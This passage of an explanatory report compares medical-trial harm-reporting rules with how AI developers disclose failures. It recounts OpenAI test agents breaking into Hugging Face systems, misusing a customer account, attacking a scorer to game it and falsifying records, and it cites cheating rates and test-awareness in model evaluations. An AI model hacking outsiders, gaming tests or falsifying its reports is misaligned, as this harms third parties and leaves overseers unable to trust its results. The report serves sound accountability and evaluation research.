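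On the same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a separate review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

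Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents broke in mostly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer. The agents already had a way to produce the answers. This corrected OpenAI's statement in July that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. In a European device trial, the correction would be a "new finding", which the sponsor has to send to regulators within days of learning it, but OpenAI was free to publish it when the review was ready.

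OpenAI chose the dates the review covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. The reviewers reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They also said they knew a harsh review might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

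Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents, and that its technical report contained none of the code or real messages that would let outsiders check it. OpenAI's shorter summary, published the same day, did quote some messages. OpenAI also did not name one outside service where the agents had used a customer's account.

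The most important gap is that neither document properly explains why the staff who saw the signs in May didn't alert the right colleagues, or why the staff on call in June let the test continue. A device regulator would probably have started with those questions. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such signs, and the METR and Redwood review didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation.

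### What the law required, and what device rules would have added

OpenAI had no duty under California law to report any of this. The state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's clause on loss of control requires a death or an injury, and there was none. The clause on models that deceive their developer comes closer to applying. Wijk and colleagues checked records and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, and the test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception. But the agents were trying to fool a scorer, which may not count as one of the developer's "controls or monitoring", and the deception would also have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

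New York's law wasn't yet in force, and in its final form it would have made no difference. Alex Bores, its sponsor, said publicly that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that lobbying weakened it before the governor signed it. "The law shouldn't give them a choice," Bores wrote in a post that Booth quotes.

Under Part 812, a company that runs a trial with its own employees is the sponsor, and the employees are the investigators. If something like the device rules had applied instead, OpenAI's testing staff would have had to report to the company, and the company to a regulator. The table shows the latest date on which the regulator would have heard, for each event that could have started the clock. It skips US federal holidays and uses Europe's slower, seven-day limit for the sponsor. The last row has no investigator's step because the people in charge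 of OpenAI's response knew about that incident straight away.

| Event that starts the clock | Latest US date | Latest EU date |
|---|---|---|
| Late May sighting (taken as 26 May) | 24 June | 5 June |
| Alert of 27 June | 27 July | 7 July |
| Security incident of 5 July | 17 July | 12 July |

The break-in began on 11 July. Under either set of rules, a regulator would have received a report about the late May sighting more than two weeks before that. If the clock had started with the June alert, the European deadline would still have fallen before the break-in, but the American one would have come six days after OpenAI's public announcement. Ten working days for each step is too slow for this kind of failure, because the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to broad control over several parts in under 13 hours.

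Even the European deadlines help only if somebody recognises the event as reportable. In late May, as far as anyone knew, nobody outside the company had been harmed, and in June the staff on call looked at the evidence and decided that the test could go on. They might well have decided that there was nothing to report, too. OpenAI is now writing internal rules about which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test. The rules should help with the problem of May and June, but they don't by themselves bring in a regulator.

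The device rule on restarting trials would probably have made the most difference. A sponsor that has stopped a trial because of an unreasonable risk needs outside approval to resume it. OpenAI decided on its own to resume its hacking tests two days after opening the July incident. An outside reviewer could have asked what else the agents had been doing, and the answer was already in the company's records. But the rule applies only if the sponsor decides that the risk was unreasonable, and OpenAI's leaders seem to have thought in July that they were dealing with an ordinary security fault.

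### The disclosures that followed

Other developers disclosed incidents after OpenAI did, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Anthropic said its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, and Meta said one of its models had hacked another company. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal that one of its agents had got into a government health statistics portal on 18 June.

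The same start-up, Irregular, was running the tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google. Its spokesperson linked Meta's episode to a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The duty to warn every hospital in a trial is meant for this situation. If Google had been obliged to report in May, and a regulator had passed the warning on, Irregular's other clients could have checked their own tests.

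An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. That supports the claim that developers hold most of the evidence of failure. It also means the public list of incidents depends partly on which companies chose to speak and which a journalist happened to ask.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Read literally, the device rules wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face incident. In US law, a trial's "subject" is a human being who takes part, either as someone the device is used on or as a member of the control group. Hugging Face is a company and was not a participant, and nobody's health suffered. Europe's definition of an adverse event is broader and includes harm to "other persons", but the harm still has to be medical. A version for AI would need to count damage to outsiders' property and systems. It would also need to require telling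 the injured party, because reports in a device trial go to regulators, ethics boards and investigators, and so would not have gone to Hugging Face.

The kind of test is a deeper mismatch. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the company was running it on its own computers. The medical equivalent is a manufacturer trying out a prototype on a laboratory bench, where the urgent reporting rules don't apply because no patient is involved. Leaving out bench tests makes sense for a pacemaker, which can't hurt anyone outside the laboratory during the test, but a model with internet access can harm people elsewhere. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs may be a closer match for this stage of AI development, since their safety rules are meant to protect people outside the building as well as the staff.

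## Reporting harms in the published trial

Doctors deciding whether to use the stroke tool will read the journal article, not the urgent reports. Suppose the trial put 1,000 patients in each group, four patients in the tool group received somebody else's result, and the article has one sentence on harms:

> The tool was safe and well tolerated, with no unexpected device-related side effects.

Sentences like this are common in trial reports. The investigators may believe what they wrote, but a reader can't learn from it which harms they looked for, what happened to the control group, or that one woman lost her speech.

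### The items that matter most

CONSORT Harms 2022 adds three new items to the main CONSORT checklist and modifies 13 existing ones, mostly by including harms where the old wording covered only benefits.

Under item 6a, authors state which harms they planned to look for, and how and when they looked. Timing alone can determine whether they find a harm. Heparin, a blood thinner, can cause a dangerous clotting disorder that appears 5 to 14 days after treatment starts. Junqueira and colleagues describe a trial whose investigators checked for it only on days 1 to 5 after surgery. Researchers who later pooled the evidence on the disorder had to leave that trial out.

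A list made in advance also limits which harms authors can leave out once they have seen the results. Earlier guidance told authors to focus on the most clinically important harms. Junqueira and colleagues advise against this because people disagree about which harms are important, and authors can choose whichever definition suits them afterwards.

Swapped results fall under item 6c, one of the new items, because nobody planned to look for them. Under this item, authors explain how they found harms they had not listed in advance and what rule they used to choose which ones to report. The method matters because patients give different answers to "Have you experienced anything abnormal since the last visit?" and to a questionnaire that names each symptom. Authors often report only harms that affected at least 5% of participants, but Junqueira and colleagues strongly recommend against any such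 threshold. Four swapped results in 1,000 scans is 0.4%, so a 5% threshold would remove them from the paper. Grouping harms can have a similar effect, for instance when authors count migraines as headaches or count serious bleeding together with bruises.

Item 16 covers denominators, which can change within a single paper. In one trial of intravenous iron for pregnant women, the authors reported serious harms among 958 women in the iron group but minor harms at six weeks among only 737. Many authors report harms for a "safety population", usually everyone who received at least one dose, but they use the term inconsistently. In the stroke trial, the tool might fail to read the images of 40 patients who moved during the scan. If the authors count only the other 960, they leave out people who may have waited longest for treatment.

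Authors who measured a harm and left it out of the article must give a reason and say where readers can find the data (item 17a2, also new). Journals limit the length of articles, so authors aren't expected to report every headache in the main text. The item is there because a partial list of harms can be very misleading to readers who don't know it is partial.

Item 17b recommends reporting both relative effects (the ratio of the two groups' rates) and absolute effects (the difference between them). Junqueira and colleagues illustrate this with a large trial comparing albiglutide, a diabetes drug, with a placebo. Six patients on the drug and five on the placebo had pancreatic cancer, out of more than 4,700 in each group. A reader who saw only that the cancer was 20% more common with the drug would probably worry about it more than the counts justify. Reactions at the injection site were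 almost three times as common with the drug, a much larger absolute difference of 1.2 extra cases per 100 patients.

Absolute figures can also mislead when a product will be used on a large scale. A rate of 0.4% looks negligible in a trial, but at that rate a hospital chain that scans 100,000 patients a year would swap about 400 results.

The last new item, 17c, has authors write "zero" for a harm they looked for and didn't find. If a paper doesn't mention brain haemorrhage, researchers who pool trials can't tell whether nobody had one or nobody checked. In a heart failure trial of the drug dapagliflozin, with more than 3,100 patients in each group, the authors listed zero cases of Fournier's gangrene, a rare and destructive infection, in both groups. Other researchers can add those zeros to their totals. But a harm with no cases among 1,000 patients could still have a true rate as high as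 about 3 in 1,000.

### Words to avoid

Junqueira and colleagues discourage almost every descriptive word in the stroke paper's sentence. "Safe" could mean that no harm occurred, or that the authors thought the benefits outweighed the harms. "Well tolerated" is just as vague. "Side effect" doesn't identify the effect as harmful, and the patient representatives who helped with the checklist felt that the term plays harms down. Junqueira and colleagues also advise authors to report all harms, including those that investigators judge unrelated to the treatment, so a paper shouldn't report only "device-related" ones.

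"Unexpected" is a harder case. Junqueira and colleagues advise against "anticipated" and "unanticipated" because readers can't tell who anticipated which events or how the events were collected. US device law can rely on the distinction because the law refers to the trial plan, but most readers of a journal article have never seen that plan.

Several of the published passages that Junqueira and colleagues reprint as good examples still use "safety" or "side effects" for harms, and each time they add a note telling readers not to copy the wording.

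### The sentence rewritten

With invented numbers, a version that meets the six items could read as follows:

> We assigned 1,000 patients to the tool and 1,000 to usual reading, and analysed all of them in their original groups, including 40 whose scans the tool could not read. We named three harms in the trial plan: a delay of more than an hour in treating a large clot, death within 90 days, and brain haemorrhage after treatment for a stroke that the patient did not have. Two doctors who did not know the patients' groups checked every record for all three. Before day 90 we lost contact with 6 patients in the tool group and 9 in the control group. We had not planned to look for results attached to the wrong patient, but an investigator reported one in the fourth month, and we then checked every scan in both groups. We found four, all in the tool group, and one of these patients permanently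 lost her speech. We also recorded falls in hospital but omit them for lack of space; the counts for both groups are in the online data file.

| Harm | Tool | Usual reading | Relative risk (95% interval) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in treating a large clot | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 2.4 (1.2 to 5.0) | 1.4 (0.3 to 2.5) |
| Death within 90 days | 118 of 994 (11.9%) | 112 of 991 (11.3%) | 1.05 (0.82 to 1.34) | 0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) |
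| Haemorrhage after treatment for a stroke the patient did not have | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | Cannot be calculated | 0 |
| Result attached to the wrong patient | 4 of 1,000 (0.4%) | 0 of 1,000 | Cannot be calculated | 0.4 |

The intervals show the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Delays in treating large clots more than doubled, an increase of about 14 patients per 1,000, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The figures for deaths are inconclusive, since they fit anything from 22 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to 34 more. Reporting only that mortality "did not differ significantly" would hide this uncertainty. These results don't prove that hospitals should reject the tool, which may have sped up treatment for hundreds of other patients, but readers can now compare the harms with that possible benefit.

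### Harms in the main checklist

The main checklist has covered harms in more detail since April 2025. The 2010 version had a single line on them, for "all important harms or unintended effects". The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) drops the word "important" and requires authors to report all harms in each group. They must also include harms in the trial's objectives, explain how they defined and assessed them, describe the statistics used to compare them, and give the dates of follow-up for harms.

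The 30 items still have no separate line for omitted harms or for zeros. The new wording also keeps "unintended events", a phrase that Junqueira and colleagues consider meaningless because all harms are unintended. Hopewell and colleagues recommend that authors keep using the existing specialist checklists until someone aligns them with the new version. The stroke paper would therefore need to follow CONSORT 2025, CONSORT Harms, and a third checklist because the device uses AI.

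### When the AI makes a mistake

An AI tool can make many mistakes that harm no one, and a table of harms won't show them. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds an AI-specific part to item 19 (harms) of the main checklist. Trial authors must describe the results of any analysis of performance errors and how they identified them. If they didn't plan or do such an analysis, they must justify leaving it out.

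Liu and colleagues give two reasons for singling out AI. Its errors can be hard to foresee or even notice, since an invisible change to a medical image may reverse the diagnosis. Software also spreads easily, so a single fault could harm patients in many hospitals. A published list of errors would help doctors decide which patients they can safely use the tool for.

The weak point is the definition of a performance error. It is an instance in which the AI fails to perform as expected, and CONSORT-AI leaves it to investigators to specify what that includes, preferably on the basis of earlier evidence. Suppose that in the stroke trial the tool missed 23 large clots and 37 small strokes, raised 90 false alarms and swapped 4 results. Investigators could comply with item 19 by reporting an error rate of 2.3%, if they count only missed large clots, or 15.4%, if they count everything. They could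 also comply while arguing that the missed small strokes aren't errors, because the trial plan warned that the tool would miss some and it therefore performed as expected.

Investigators need some discretion over their definition, because a false alarm matters far more in cancer screening than in a spelling checker. But the item does not require them to fix that definition before they see the results, whereas item 6a does for planned harms. There is also no standard for what counts as a good reason to skip the analysis.

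Another checklist, DECIDE-AI, is for the earlier stage when doctors first try an AI tool on a small number of real patients. Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups, and it focuses on the tool's usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials, according to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints its 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. Errors are easier to fix at this stage, before thousands of patients depend on the tool. Human factors belong here because the tool's effect on patients depends partly on how clinicians respond to it. A radiologist may overrule a misread scan before it does damage, for example, or a team may have learned to ignore alerts, even correct ones.

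### How to analyse errors

Neither CONSORT-AI nor the harms checklist explains how to do an error analysis. In 2022 Xiaoxuan Liu, the first author of CONSORT-AI, and several co-authors published a method called the medical algorithmic audit. Auditors first work out how the tool could go wrong in the clinic, which parts of the system could contribute, and what would happen to the patient. Then they test for those errors. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) classifies three kinds of test as performance error analysis.

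In exploratory error analysis, people review the tool's mistakes one by one, looking for a common feature. In the stroke trial, they might find that all four swapped results came from scans that arrived within a second of another scan. The four errors would then be evidence of what Kale and colleagues call a failure mode, a tendency to malfunction under particular conditions. Once a failure mode is identified, engineers can fix it, and other hospitals can watch for the conditions that trigger it.

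Subgroup analysis compares error rates between kinds of patient or task. A tool that misses 6% of strokes overall might miss 3% in men and 9% in women, if the trial included equal numbers of strokes in each group. Trials are rarely large enough to show whether such differences are real, so researchers often need more data before they can draw a conclusion from a subgroup result.

In adversarial testing, the auditors try to make the tool fail. They might feed it blurred scans, scans from an unfamiliar machine, or two scans at the same instant. Of the three methods, only adversarial testing could have revealed the swapping fault before it affected a patient.

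Researchers also look for "inhuman errors", which no competent doctor would make. Kale and colleagues give the example of an AI that misses badly displaced fractures, where the bone is visibly out of place. Such errors don't show up in an average accuracy figure, and they are dangerous because doctors tend to assume that a tool that finds hairline cracks will also find obvious breaks.

### How often authors follow the checklists

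Before they revised CONSORT Harms, Junqueira and colleagues examined 13 earlier reviews, which had checked 522 trials against the 2004 version. Depending on the item, between 9% and 69% of the trials had reported it. Trials published after 2004 did only slightly better than those published before, and for half of the items, the share of trials reporting them never exceeded 50%. Authors had particular trouble with items that combined several requirements. One item had five parts, from how the investigators collected data on harms to their rules for stopping the trial.

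Junqueira and colleagues suggest that harms are under-reported because of poor planning and limited space in journals. Investigators also leave out harms when they aren't convinced that the treatment caused them. And people who stop treatment because it harmed them often drop out of the trial, so their later data are missing. All of this makes treatments look less harmful than they are. Patients who hear about a possible harm are more likely to report it, which can cause over-reporting, but Junqueira and colleagues think that under-reporting is more common.

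Three reviews differ widely on how often AI trials address performance errors. Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022) found in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* that 38 of 41 trials had not analysed them. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) found in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* that 77% of 65 trials complied with item 19. In the newest review, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that only 27 of 74 trial reports fully met the item. Nearly all the tools in those trials were large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

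| Review | Trials | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plana and colleagues | 41, published up to October 2021 | The investigators analysed performance errors | 3 (7%) |
| Martindale and colleagues | 65, published from September 2020 to September 2022 | The report met item 19, or the item did not apply | 77% |
| Ko and colleagues | 74 reports, published from 2022 to April 2026 | The report met every part of item 19 | 27 (36.5%) |

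The figures in the table aren't directly comparable, so they shouldn't be read as a rise followed by a fall. In the earliest review, 25 of the 41 trials were published before 2021, when CONSORT-AI was at most a few months old, so most of the investigators had no such checklist to follow. The 77% includes trials to which the reviewers thought the item didn't apply, and authors could also comply by justifying the lack of an analysis. Martindale and colleagues themselves write that relatively few trials reported error analyses. Ko and colleagues were much stricter, requiring authors who had analysed errors to explain how they identified them, report cases, discuss the implications and set out ways to reduce the risk. Some of the other 47 reports probably contain a partial analysis.

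None of the reviews, including smaller ones of particular fields, supports the view that thorough error analysis is normal in AI trials. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* covers 35 trials and finds information on error analysis missing from the trial plans as well as the published results, which suggests that many investigators never intended to look for errors. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found that two of 11 studies had planned to monitor adverse events, and three mentioned errors or malfunctions, mostly incidental ones such as poor images and software glitches. It found no severe adverse events attributed to the AI, but this is weak reassurance given how little monitoring there was.

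Reporting is no better in early studies. According to *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, the typical study in that field reported 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific DECIDE-AI items. No study reported whether the AI's recommendations, the equipment or the users had caused any errors.

### Errors in chatbot trials

Item 19 is harder to apply to chatbots. Seven of the 65 trials that Martindale and colleagues reviewed tested chatbots, for purposes such as mental health support and exercise coaching. The reviewers found it difficult to define a performance error when an AI delivers counselling or therapy. A fluent, kind reply that is slightly wrong for the patient is harder to spot than nonsense. They suggest that investigators might report the AI's harmful effects instead, but concede that these may also be hard to detect.

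CONSORT-AI also requires authors to state the version of the algorithm they tested, but only 23% of the reports that Ko and colleagues read did so fully. Many gave just a chatbot's name, such as "GPT-4", which covers several versions that perform differently. Performance also depends on settings. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers gave GPT-4o the same four emergency cases hundreds of times. When they raised the temperature, a setting for how much the model's answers vary, from 0 to 1, the accuracy of its leading diagnosis fell from 100% to 89.4%. An error rate from a trial therefore applies to the version and settings tested, but CONSORT-AI has no item for settings. Ko and colleagues want an extension of the checklist that covers settings and names types of error specific to generative AI.

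### Endorsement and enforcement

A journal endorses a checklist by recommending or requiring it in its instructions to authors. More than 500 medical journals have endorsed CONSORT, but only a small fraction of them endorse its extensions, according to Junqueira and colleagues. Martindale and colleagues checked the instructions of the 52 journals that had published the 65 trials they studied. Twenty-eight required the general 2010 CONSORT checklist. Only two, *The Lancet Digital Health* and *The Lancet Gastroenterology*, required CONSORT-AI, and one more recommended it. Reports of 41 of the trials did not mention using any reporting checklist.

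Endorsement seems to go with better reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which papers in endorsing journals reported 25 of 27 items more completely. They add that nobody can prove endorsement was the cause. Careful authors may prefer strict journals, or those journals may have better editors.

To enforce the checklist, an editor would check the paper against it and send the paper back if something is missing. The figures on endorsement don't show how often this happens. Hopewell and colleagues strongly recommend that authors submit a completed checklist showing where the paper addresses each item. Martindale and colleagues propose submission software that asks authors for their study type and then gives them the right checklist. Both ideas would help authors who had never heard of CONSORT-AI. But an author could still enter a page number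 next to item 19 when the page contains only a sentence like the one at the start of this section, so someone would still have to read the page.

The chatbot trials suggest that awareness of CONSORT-AI alone is not enough to get performance errors reported. Nine of the 74 reports cited the guideline, and these met 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the rest. However, Ko and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in the reporting of performance errors, though with only nine reports in one group they could easily have missed a modest difference.

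Checklists also can't improve the reporting of harms if a device is never tested in a trial. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for evidence on all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. They could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial and 0.9%, or about 12, to a peer-reviewed publication. For nearly all the others, doctors have no published trial to check for harms.

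## The harms checklist applied to AI safety papers and system cards

Most general-purpose AI models also reach the public without a randomised trial. Their developers and outside researchers publish other kinds of evidence, and the harms checklist suits some of it much better than the rest. A randomised study of people using AI is a trial in the ordinary sense, so the checklist applies directly. In a test of a model on its own, researchers give the model a task many times and count how often it does something wrong, so runs take the place of patients. Only some of the checklist's items apply to these tests. The checklist needs the most adaptation for system cards, because a card collects many tests, often the developer's own, to explain a decision to release a model.

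### Randomised studies of people

The harms checklist is easy to apply to persuasion experiments because they have participants, random assignment and usually a control group. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 models. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by the models and found that methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

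By CONSORT-AI's standards, this is an unusually large analysis of performance errors. It can't replace a harms section, though, because it gives the number of claims rather than the number of people harmed. A relevant harm might be a false belief that participants still held a month later, measured against how often the control group held the same belief.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied possible harms by having 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which meets the checklist item on naming harms in advance. But every group used a chatbot, and the groups differed only in whether it spoke or wrote and in what people discussed with it. The study can therefore compare voice with text, but it can't show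 whether participants would have been less lonely without a chatbot. Heavier users were lonelier, but this may only be because lonely people used it more.

### Translating the items

The key items need new wording for tests without human subjects. The table gives one possible version, with an extra column for system cards.

| Item in a medical trial | In a test of a model | In a system card |
|---|---|---|
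| Harms named in advance (6a) | What counts as a failure, written down before the first run | The risks tested and, for each, the result that would have delayed release |
| How investigators found unplanned harms (6c) | How testers found other failures, and how they chose which to report | The same, including failures that staff saw while using the model internally |
| Denominator (16) | Number of scenarios, runs per scenario and runs excluded | These numbers for every test |
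| Version of the algorithm (CONSORT-AI 5) | Exact model version, settings, tools and active safeguards | Which version each test used, and whether it is the one on release |
| Results for each group (17a) | Results for a comparison model or for people on the same tasks | Results for the previous model under the same conditions |
| Omitted outcomes (17a2) | Measures left out, with reasons | Tests that the developer ran but did not report, with reasons |
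| Zero events (17c) | "0 of 200 runs" in place of "no failures observed" | The same, with the highest failure rate that the result can't rule out |

Some AI safety research already meets several of these items. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports cheating in all the capability tests it examined. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI counts an action as cheating if the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal and it is either banned by the rules or outside the task. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs (about 67), and GPT-5.5 in 11.4% of its 475 (about 54). If the two models were equally prone to cheat, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five. A reader who saw only the percentages might well conclude that the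 newer model was more honest.

Another AISI test, described in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is a good example of reporting the conditions. Three OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with them on. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Authors should explain this kind of exclusion under the checklist's item on denominators. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but if it also had 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%.

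The item on unplanned failures is harder to satisfy, because the way people search affects how much they find. NIST, the US standards agency, looked for cheating in records of earlier tests collected for other purposes. A software tool flagged suspicious runs, and people checked every case that NIST reported. NIST warns that the tool may have missed some cases and that the figures are not an absolute measure of any model's behaviour. Checking the flagged runs removes false alarms, but people would also need to check a sample of the unflagged runs to estimate how many cases the tool missed.

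The way researchers search for failures can make the resulting rates unusable for comparing models. Anthropic's alignment researchers published rough estimates of how often certain failures occur, but warned that they had deliberately looked for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models. A model could have a lower rate because nobody found the scenario that would make it fail. A medical trial report would need a similar warning if the investigators had asked only one group of patients about headaches.

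### What has no counterpart

In the stroke trial, the control group showed how many patients would have died or ended up disabled anyway. A test of how often a model cheats has no such group, because nobody can run the task without a model.

Researchers can trace some harms without a control group. If an agent deletes a file during a test, the logs show what deleted it. But a control group also shows whether people would be better off without the product, which a comparison model can't show. EconoTimes calls GPT-5.6 Sol "the control model", but the medical equivalent would be an older drug rather than no treatment. An agent that cheats half as often as its predecessor might still cheat far more than the employee whose work it takes over.

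The nearest substitute is to give people the same tasks. For misuse, researchers can compare people with access to a model to people with only a search engine. This is again a randomised study of people, so the full checklist applies.

Runs also differ statistically from patients, because many runs can share one scenario. A thousand patients differ in age, illness and luck, so a trial of them provides evidence about how the next patient will fare. A thousand runs of one scenario measure only that scenario, though very precisely. A test with 25 scenarios and five runs of each is closer to examining 25 patients five times each than to examining 125 patients once, and its result applies to other situations only as far as those 25 scenarios resemble them.

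Blinding partly applies to AI safety research. In a trial, the people who judge whether the device caused an event should not know which group the patient was in, since this knowledge can bias them, as Junqueira and colleagues warn. Researchers can likewise hide a model's name from whoever decides whether a run involved cheating. Hiding the test from the model is much harder because some models show signs of recognizing when they are being tested.

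Human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating, even when they are unbiased. To address this, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) proposes planting loopholes in the tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted loopholes, but it would not by itself catch an agent that found a different one. It therefore helps much more with the checklist item on named failures than with the item on unplanned ones.

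### Standards for reporting AI tests

AI researchers have also written reporting standards. The closest to CONSORT is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist for how developers report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its three lead authors, working independently, started with a co-author's earlier checklist and added items for shortcomings they had seen in recent reports. They revised the result after expert reviewers commented on it. A report gets 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and 0 otherwise.

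The medical checklists went through a slower process. Junqueira and colleagues surveyed 211 people in one round and 92 in the next, including patients, journal editors and industry staff, and required at least 68% agreement. For CONSORT-AI, Liu and colleagues required 80% agreement at a 31-person meeting. Their item on poor-quality input data got only 77% at first and passed after they reworded it. STREAM has less formal backing, but a field that releases new models every few weeks could hardly wait years for a checklist. Its developers expect to update it.

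STREAM's content overlaps a good deal with that of the medical checklists. It covers the version tested, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the scores and the comparison with human performance. It also covers what result would indicate a dangerous capability or rule one out. CONSORT needs no equivalent item because a death is a bad outcome however the researchers interpret it. STREAM is less help with omissions, because a reader can grade only the tests that a developer has described, not those it ran and left out.

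A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. The reports predate STREAM, so the comparison can serve as a baseline but can't show whether developers follow the standard. One aim was to learn which recommendations developers would find hard to carry out.

Since then, guidance has spread beyond chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) advises on how to design, run and report tests of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm. That likelihood is closer to the medical idea of a harm than STREAM's subject, which is what a model would be capable of if someone misused it. Anthropic also explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.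 A card that made such a claim would need to show that both models took the same tests under the same conditions.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the independence of outside evaluators. Its medical counterpart is the CONSORT item on who paid for a trial and what role the funders had.

### A system card: GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI meets the checklist item on naming failures in advance by naming broad risks. The card has sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, where OpenAI assesses the models against "High" and "Critical" thresholds.

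OpenAI also separates the tests that inform these assessments from "additional informational assessments". Trial authors similarly separate planned analyses from exploratory ones. This separation makes it harder for a company to base its argument on whichever test gave the best result, provided the company separated the tests before it saw the results.

The card's section on the use of the models inside OpenAI is also useful, because the Hugging Face break-in showed how much can go wrong before a release. The card also has a change log, which matters because OpenAI can edit the card at any time.

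These capability sections still fall short of a list of harms. A threshold for biological capability concerns what the model could do for someone who misused it. It does not measure how often the model gives ordinary users dangerous answers about medicine, which needs a separate test with its own definition of failure. Organizing the sections by known risk also makes it easy to leave out harms that fit under none of the headings.

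A system card that names two models only partly satisfies the item about versions. It also has to say which model each result came from and whether the version tested was the one released. The items on runs, comparison models and zeros can't be graded once for a whole card, because a developer can report the number of runs for one test and omit it for the next. A fair grader would have to grade each test separately, as STREAM does for a narrower subject.

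The item on unreported tests is the hardest to verify, because readers can't tell from a card alone whether it lists every test. In medicine, readers can compare a paper with the trial's plan and public registration. If AI developers registered their tests before running them, readers could check a card the same way.

Few readers will go through a card at that level of detail. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on this one, deliberately skips the many results that look as expected. That is sensible for a commentary, but those results include the zeros that other researchers would need to pool tests, so they have to be in the card in a form that someone can extract.

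### An outside test: Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, on 1 December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

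| Item | Grade for the cheating benchmark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failure types named in advance | Met for new models | Gray Swan writes the scenarios, then runs each new release on them |
| How testers found unplanned failures | Mostly missed | Public competitions turn up new attacks on models, but these are a different problem from cheating |
| Number of runs | Partly met | 25 scenarios and five repeats per variant, but no total with the headline score |
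| Exact version | Partly met | The headline results give a name and a date, without settings |
| Comparison model | Met | 20 models |
| Tests not reported | Partly met | Gray Swan undertakes to publish every result, which outsiders can't easily confirm |
| Zeros with sample size | Does not arise for the overall scores | The lowest score is 0.8% |

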